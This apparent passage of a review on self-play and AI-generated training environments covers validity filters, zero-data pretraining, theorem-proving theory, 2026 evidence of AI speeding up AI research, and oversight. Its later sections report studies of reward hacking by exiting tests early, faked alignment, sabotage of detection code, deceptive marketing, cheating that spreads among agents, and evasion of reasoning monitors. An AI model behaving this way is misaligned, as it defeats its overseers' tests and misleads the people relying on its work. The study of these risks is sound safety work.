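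The solver was rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other answers. In the agreement version, it answered each task 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the 16 that matched it. The proposer's reward was higher when the solver did badly, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had predicted. A repeat of the experiment used a much simpler language with 15 operations, in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number.

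| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own prediction | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own prediction | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
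| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own prediction | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter, the model learned under every reward tested, even when neither reward used the true output. The filter gives the model no information about the right answer, but it ensures that one exists. Suppose nine of the 16 answers to a valid task are right and the other seven are all different. If the reward is based on agreement, each right answer gets 9/16 and each wrong one gets 1/16, so agreement is a fairly good sign that an answer is right.

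A program that crashes or gives a different result each time has no right answer for the solver to converge on. The solver can most easily make its 16 answers agree by giving the same stock reply to every program. Each answer then earns 1, more than a right answer to the valid task, so the solver earns the most on tasks that teach it nothing. Within about 200 steps, its answers agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. Training could not correct this, because it works by comparing better and worse answers, and all 16 now earned the same reward.

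Rewarding the true output didn't help in Python either, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output could change between runs. For example, a program that prints an unordered set of words may print them in a different order next time, so even a careful prediction can be marked wrong. Programs in the simple language can't vary this way, so solvers rewarded for the true output stayed close to their starting accuracy even without a filter. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse in that language.

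Pu and colleagues conclude that deciding which tasks to admit matters more than designing the reward. Their results support this only for the rewards they tried. Their proposer's reward is highest for tasks that the solver never gets right, which encourages unanswerable ones. Absolute Zero gives no reward for such tasks. Pu and colleagues didn't try this, and it might have prevented some of the damage.

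They also found that, without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster in Python when the proposer's reward used the true output. They suspect that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver could reach a false consensus more easily. But in the simple language, the version with this proposer ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18, so the effect may not be general.

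Small leaks in the filter were hard to notice. When the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 0.65 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak. Even then, an average over a broader mix of tests stayed slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

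Starting with a strict filter and loosening it later didn't make leaks safe. In one run, the researchers introduced a 5% leak after 150 steps. After another 350 steps, accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.69 under the strict filter. This is puzzling because the same leak had done little harm when it was present from the start.

But learning can stall even with a strict filter. Eventually fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were both valid and suitably difficult, and progress stopped once the solver had used up the older ones. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside. A validity filter also doesn't ensure that tasks are useful, as with the cluttered problems in formal mathematics.

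### Pretraining without data

The models in these filter experiments had already trained on a lot of human text and code. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, instead started from two neural networks that had random weights: a *generator* that writes computer programs and a *learner* that predicts the programs' output. Neither network trained on text, images or any other data from the world.

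The programs use a minimal language with eight basic instructions, such as moving along a strip of memory, adding 1 to a cell or repeating a block. The researchers added ten shortcuts for common combinations. Given enough time and memory, the language can express any computation, and every string of instructions runs without an error. Each round goes as follows:

1. The generator writes new programs, and the system adds some older programs and slightly altered copies of successful ones.
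2. A simulated machine runs each program and records its output as a sequence of bytes, numbers from 0 to 255.
3. The learner trains to predict each byte from the ones before it.
4. The generator trains to write programs that earn more reward.

Rewarding difficulty would have failed here because a program can print random bytes, which nobody can ever learn to predict. The generator instead earns reward for learning progress. If θ_e stands for the learner's weights in the current round e, the reward for a program with output y is, in simplified form,

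$$r = \left|\nabla L(y;\theta_e) \cdot (\theta_{e/2} - \theta_e)\right|$$

The *gradient*, ∇L, shows how training on y would push the weights. The second factor is how far the weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far. Suppose the learner has only two weights, and since halfway the first has moved by 3 and the second has not moved. An output the learner already predicts perfectly has a gradient of (0, 0) and gets a reward of 0. Random bytes that push only the second weight, with a gradient of (0, 2), also get a reward of 0. A sequence that pushes the first weight by 2 gets a reward of 2 × 3 = 6, because it builds on something the learner has been able to learn.

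The researchers then tested the learner on real data, all converted to bytes. As they spent more computation C, its loss followed the same kind of curve that He and colleagues fitted to variety in environments:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. The last column of the table gives the fraction of the rest of the loss that ten times as much computation removes, which is 1 − 10^(−α).

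| Data | α from self-play | α from published work that trains on such data | Cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 | 25% |
| Small colour photographs | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 | 28% |
| Recorded speech (8-bit) | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 | 45% |
| Melodies | 0.249 | – | 44% |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 | 63% |

The larger exponents don't mean that self-play produces better models, because its curves start higher and level off at a higher loss. A one-million-parameter version needed 5.34 bits to encode each byte of web text. Treating all 256 bytes as equally likely takes 8 bits, but a prediction based only on how often each character occurs in English would take fewer than 5.34. Larger models needed fewer bits than the small one. On DNA, the same small version needed 2.29 bits per byte. The data uses only eight symbols, four letters in upper and lower case, so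 treating those eight as equally likely takes 3 bits. Predicting the case as well would lower this to about 2. The steep curve for DNA may therefore not reflect any learning about biology.

The most important comparison is with random programs in the same language, written without a generator that learns. Learners trained on these improved much more slowly, and the small version needed 7.75 bits per byte of web text. Self-play found programs that print Fibonacci numbers and cubic sequences within 512 rounds. The researchers found neither among 164 million random programs, enough for about 160,000 rounds. So access to every possible program isn't much use without a way to find the instructive ones.

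It is less clear how much of this improvement is due to the reward. When Cowsik and colleagues shuffled the rewards among programs, the small version needed 5.96 bits on text and kept about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs. On images, it kept only about a third. Replaying and altering old programs may account for some of the improvement that remained.

Self-play was better training than hand-designed grammars for images, music and speech, but worse for text and code. The grammars generate nested sequences a little like sentences. After self-play, the learner could also pick up new tasks, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from examples without further training.

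"Zero data" has one small exception. The researchers chose the learning rate, batch size and other settings that gave the best average results on web text and DNA, so real data influenced the settings but never directly changed the weights. They tuned the random-program baseline on the same data, so the tuning doesn't explain self-play's advantage over it.

The researchers trained the self-play learner further on real data to test whether practice on programs might help ordinary training. It reached its final performance on recorded sounds after 320 million bytes, compared with 496 million for a network that started from random weights. The difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end, and the comparison does not count the training done in self-play. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether a large language model would benefit too.

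Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by dividing what natural data teaches into two parts. *Universal structure*, such as repetition and nesting, appears in many kinds of data. *Contingent information* is specific to our world. They extend the usual formula for the loss accordingly:

$$\text{loss} = E + a\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,F^{-\beta} + c\,S^{-\gamma}$$

N is the size of the model, F is the amount of contingent information in its training, and S is the amount of universal structure. Each of the last three terms shrinks as its quantity grows, but more self-play increases only S. A learner can discover from self-play that a name mentioned once is likely to come up again, but not that the capital of France is Paris. The F term therefore stays large, which would explain why the loss levels off too high. The formula fits the results, but the researchers haven't measured F and S separately.

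This experiment resembles training the third network in the proposed test of whether text from other minds is special, since that network learns from the output of computer programs. It shows that networks can learn something from structure without human authors that carries over to text, but it hasn't shown that they learn nearly as much from such structure as from text.

### When proved theorems multiply

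Mathematics should suit a closed loop best, because everything the loop needs follows from axioms. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, worked out conditions under which the number of theorems a system can prove grows exponentially. They treat all theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if any prover that can prove one has a reasonable chance of proving the other.

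The system starts with theorems it has proofs for, and trains a prover that succeeds on nearly all of them with probability at least p. The proposer then picks a random neighbour of each theorem. By the definition of a link, the prover succeeds on most of these neighbours with probability at least p/2. If p is 0.4, p/2 is one success in five attempts, so 20 attempts will find a proof about 99% of the time. A proof checker confirms each proof, the new theorems become training data, and the process repeats.

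Whether this leads to exponential growth depends on how the network branches. Chen and Li require that, for any finite set of theorems, at least a fixed share 1/κ of its link ends belong to links that lead outside the set. A long chain of theorems fails this test, because a stretch of 1,000 has only two links leading out. A network that keeps branching, with three links at every theorem and no loops, passes it with κ = 3. If ε is the share of its training theorems on which the prover may fall short, the guaranteed number of provable theorems after t rounds is proportional to

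$$\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t}$$

With κ = 3 and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed number of provable theorems grows by about 10% per round, or about 12,000-fold over 100 rounds. But each round loses some chains of theorems at steps the prover can't handle, so the system needs more starting theorems the longer it runs. In the worst case, 100 rounds require 2.7 times as many.

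The proof assumes much of what is difficult in practice. The system must be able to list the neighbours of any theorem, and the network must branch without end. Chen and Li's example of a suitable set of links is a ring of related problems, each with two neighbours, which meets their conditions on difficulty but not the one on branching. Some deep theorems may also have no easier neighbours, in which case a system that moves only along links would never reach them.

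Trivial results also count as much as profound ones under the theorem, so a prover could satisfy it by learning ever longer sums. Chen and Li therefore suggest a proposer that favours variety, measured by how many theorems lie within a few steps of those the prover knows. They have not yet tested this proposer on a real system.

### Consequences and contingent facts

The data processing inequality still holds, but it rules out less than it seems to. A closed loop can discover the consequences of rules it already has, such as good play in Go, the output of a program or a theorem that follows from axioms. It can't discover facts that could have been otherwise, such as the code of a safe or whether a new drug works in patients, unless its starting data already determines them.

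A closed loop can teach a language model about much more than Go or pure mathematics, because the model starts with a huge number of contingent facts from human text. Suppose one paper reports that a drug blocks a certain enzyme, and another that the enzyme drives a disease. A model could combine them and conclude that the drug might help, even if nobody had noticed the connection. It still couldn't tell whether the drug is safe. Practising on a million invented patients wouldn't help, because the model would have decided how those patients respond.

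Simulated worlds have the same limit. In SPADE's virtual laboratory, a player can learn how a heated gas behaves according to the program's equations. If the designer got an equation wrong, the player would learn the wrong physics. Finding the mistake would take a measurement from outside the simulation, such as a thermometer reading of a real gas, because further play would use the same wrong equation.

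The boundary is less clear in practice, because some consequences take too much computation to work out. The shape of a protein follows largely from known physics, but biologists have usually found it easier to measure shapes than to calculate them. An experiment can therefore replace computation as well as supply new facts.

A closed loop also needs a way to choose among consequences, since mathematics has infinitely many and most interest no one. Chen and colleagues point out that even a perfect verifier can't determine which questions are worth asking. What people want to know is a contingent fact that doesn't follow from the axioms.

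## What self-made training means for the pace of AI and for oversight

In 2017, AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without training on human games, and people argued about how much human knowledge a machine can replace with computation. The result revived a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. They had disagreed about whether a single AI system could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario known as *foom*.

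### What AlphaGo Zero was evidence for

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took Hanson's view to be that no AI project could race ahead, because it would need centuries of accumulated knowledge and components from many specialised companies. But AlphaGo Zero discarded everything people knew about Go and became stronger. It was also fairly simple, and a single laboratory built it. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky had mainly expected such a rapid rise from an AI that improved its own design, but AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself.

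He conceded that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He expected sceptics to rely on the assumption that the real world contains many facts a machine can learn only slowly, however fast it thinks. He wanted them to state this assumption openly, because he thought relying on it would be catastrophic if it was false.

Hanson replied that the debate was about tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. Programmers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another. Most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, so finding one more tool wouldn't put one team far ahead. He had already argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

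Language models have since made that estimate look far too long. They also count against Hanson's view that broad ability requires a complicated system. Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, where a simple, standard network with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs.

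But language models became general by learning from human text, which doesn't support the idea that AI can do without accumulated human knowledge, though it does support Yudkowsky's other suggestion, that a machine might absorb such knowledge quickly. Hanson has so far been closer to the truth about whether one laboratory would leave the others behind. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis no longer counted Google DeepMind among the leading laboratories in August 2026, but that DeepMind's new models had returned it to that group by November.

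### How the loop could speed up or run down

Self-made training could lead to rapid progress through a feedback loop. A model writes training environments, the next model becomes better by practising in them, and that model then writes better environments. How far this goes depends on how much each round's gain adds to the next. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some open-ended scale, and every later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.7, the total gain approaches

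$$\frac{10}{1-0.7} \approx 33 \text{ points}$$

and progress almost stops. If r is 1, every round adds 10 points. If r is 1.2, the tenth round alone adds about 52.

Published self-play systems mostly resemble the case where r is below 1, and R-Zero stopped improving within a few rounds. Results with GPT-5.5's games in the SPADE experiments suggest that a better model doesn't necessarily write better environments.

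AI companies also use a wider loop, in which models write the training code, run experiments and analyse the results. *Recursive self-improvement* usually means this wider process, though some people reserve the term for AI that develops its successor without human help. Automating one part of the work has a limited effect. If building environments takes 20% of the time needed to develop a model, building them instantly would make development only 1.25 times as fast, because the other 80% would take as long as before.

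Computation limits the loop because a new environment is useful only once a model has practised in it. Bailey and colleagues' prover, for example, made millions of attempts while working on a fixed set of problems. Unless chips become more plentiful or training more efficient, writing environments faster just leaves more of them waiting to be used.

Verification is another limit. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. Nearly all the recent systems in their survey that revise their own answers therefore use an external check, such as running a program or searching for a source. These checks make the systems more reliable but less independent.

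Experiments take time too, even in AI research, where they often involve training a model to see whether an idea works. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* describes how Google DeepMind's Dream-RSI tries to reduce this time by building simulators from records of past experiments. Agents can then test thousands of ways of searching for a discovery without repeating every expensive experiment. Such a simulator is a self-made environment for research. It should be more reliable for ideas similar to those already tried than for really new ones.

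Finally, people have to review the agents' work. If agents produce ten times as many changes but reviewers can read only twice as many, the speed of review limits progress unless the company decides to check less.

### Measurements from 2026

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall speed-up of AI research. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), the assessment relied on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of code changes. Agents handled the rest on their own, and their share rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People remained essential for choosing research directions, planning experiments and diagnosing training problems.

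DeepMind also tracks Gemini's progress with an index based on 92 tests. After 1 April the index rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase was not statistically significant, so the figures are consistent with either a moderate speed-up or none. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

In late November, DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Xataka notes that he gave no details of the method. He also credited investments from six or seven months earlier. His statement doesn't necessarily conflict with the October report, because he was discussing four models and the report covered only one.

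Kavukcuoglu did say that self-made training is part of Gemini's development. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), Gemini generates some of its own data and explores possible solutions, looking for strategies that human data doesn't contain. Agents also control part of the computing power and run experiments with it. Google still trains on human data, because Kavukcuoglu thinks this keeps the models useful and teaches them how people want to work. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each kind of data contributes.

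Evidence from Anthropic points to a larger speed-up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and published its results on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarises them. Scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. It estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers.

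METR also gave reasons for caution, listed in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The earlier growth it used for comparison may have been unusually slow. The index also measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate general progress. Self-made training works best on the same kinds of task, so the index could rise quickly while progress on less measurable work remained slow.

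Another estimate is based on the amount of code merged. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) put this increase into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

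Progress can also accelerate because people find a better training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem before answering. Developers could have introduced this training method without help from AI.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose informative experiments, a skill the wider loop would need. It gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computation counts as twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a confidence interval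 of 1.15 to 4.37.

The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Yet their final scores kept doubling every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends are possible because later improvements on a problem usually take more computation than early ones. If an expert needs 40 hours of computation to score 0.80, a model might reach 0.80 in 17 hours and still have only 0.82 after 40. The model would be 2.3 times as efficient, but its final score would be only 2.5% higher. *TasteVal* supplies the research problems, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose worthwhile problems.

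METR's findings led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI.

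Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put this milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028. A more detailed model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to runs that match the 1.7 figure. Lifland and colleagues don't yet know why their earlier model was so wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the new dates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

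These measurements are good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research in at least one company. They are much weaker evidence about self-made environments, because none of them separates the effect of those environments from the effect of AI's help with programming and experiments.

### When a flawed score teaches more than the flaw

A flawed score can reward behaviour the designer didn't want. In the SPADE support-desk test, for example, a player could pass without doing the search. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task.

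In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined whether learning to cheat in this way affects a model's other behaviour. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with RL on real programming environments from Anthropic that they knew were vulnerable. One way to cheat was to end the test program early with the signal that normally means success.

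After the model learned to cheat on programming tests, it also misbehaved in unrelated situations. It pretended to share its developers' goals and cooperated with fictional criminals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training based on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

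When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. One plausible explanation is that forbidden cheating is associated with other bad behaviour in human text, so reinforcing one also reinforces the other. Permission to cheat weakens that association.

The researchers deliberately chose vulnerable environments and taught the model how to exploit them, so the study can't show how often this happens in ordinary training. None of the environments were written by a model, but model-written environments have plenty of flaws to exploit, as the bugs in Agent World Model's environments show. A network that writes its own tests may also fail to notice the loopholes that training then teaches it to use.

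Zhao and colleagues noted a different warning sign in Absolute Zero. While setting itself a task, their Llama model wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended more work on safety. The passage is less alarming in context, because the model was trying to invent a program whose output would be hard to predict, as its reward encouraged. Zhao and colleagues did not report that the model acted on the idea, nor did they measure how often such passages appeared. The passage is weak evidence of a dangerous goal, but it shows that training without human examples can produce reasoning nobody asked for.

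### Whether rivals make agents deceptive

In a series of posts in 2020, Ngo argued that training among other agents can shape behaviour in ways that developers can't see by reading the reward function, because the pressure comes from the other agents. For example, developers might reward agents only for collecting food. If an agent gets more food by misleading a rival, training will reinforce deception. Training may also reinforce gaining control of resources or preventing others from interfering, and these habits could be dangerous in a more capable system.

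In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to write sales pitches, election campaigns and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer to a competitor's. In the sales experiment, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, and in the election experiment, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. The models did this despite instructions to be truthful. However, a model trained to please the same audience without a competitor might also have learned to exaggerate, so the audience may have mattered more than the rivalry.

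Living among other agents might instead teach cooperation. When agents meet repeatedly, one that cheats can lose valuable partners, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest happened in animal evolution. Ngo also proposed changing the training environment to encourage better behaviour, for instance by dividing work so that some agents succeed by following others' instructions.

In 2017, DeepMind researchers led by Joel Leibo trained pairs of agents in two simple games. In one, the agents collected apples and could temporarily remove each other from the game with a beam. They became more aggressive when apples were scarce. In the other, they hunted prey and earned more if both were near the prey when it was caught. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in the apple game but more cooperative in the hunt. Whether greater ability led to conflict or cooperation therefore depended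 on what the environment rewarded.

Even cooperative agents can learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's work did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

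In Vaid's experiments, behaviour spread among agents that were teammates, so it can spread without competition. This spread also means that testing each agent alone could give a developer false confidence. But the experiments used finished models, whereas Ngo was concerned with how long training among other agents would shape models.

### What people can inspect

When a model writes an environment as code, people can read the rules and the scoring, run the program with unusual inputs and watch a model play. They can also give the highest score to a player that does nothing, or to one that breaks the instructions, and check whether the test detects this. All of this is harder when a neural network generates the world.

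AI-made training environments soon contain too much code for people to read. Agent World Model's 1,000 environments average about 2,000 lines each, or about two million lines in total. A person checking 400 lines an hour would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. SPADE's designer writes new games every four training steps, so a human reviewer could not keep up.

Reviewers can check a random sample instead. If a share f of the environments reward cheating, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

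$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 1% of environments are flawed, a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one flawed environment, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. If only 0.1% are flawed, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every flaw, which is optimistic for a 2,000-line program. It probably makes sense to look first at suspicious cases, such as environments where scores suddenly jump or the model finishes unusually quickly.

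Another language model can review far more code than a person, though it may share the designer's blind spots. People can also monitor the written reasoning of the model being trained. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes mixed results for this kind of monitoring in DeepMind's safety report. Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often evade a monitor if it has a reason to. Doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Argon also recognises that it is being tested more often than earlier models did, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

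People outside the companies can inspect much less. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster and increase the risks. Outsiders would need those details to judge how much of the progress comes from environments that models write for themselves.

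In nearly all the published systems that Chen and colleagues surveyed, an automatic check guides the improvement while people audit the results and decide what to release. Their greatest safety concern is a system that also changes its own standard of success without human review. If the standard is written as code, a person can still read it, but they have to notice that it changed and understand what the new version rewards.
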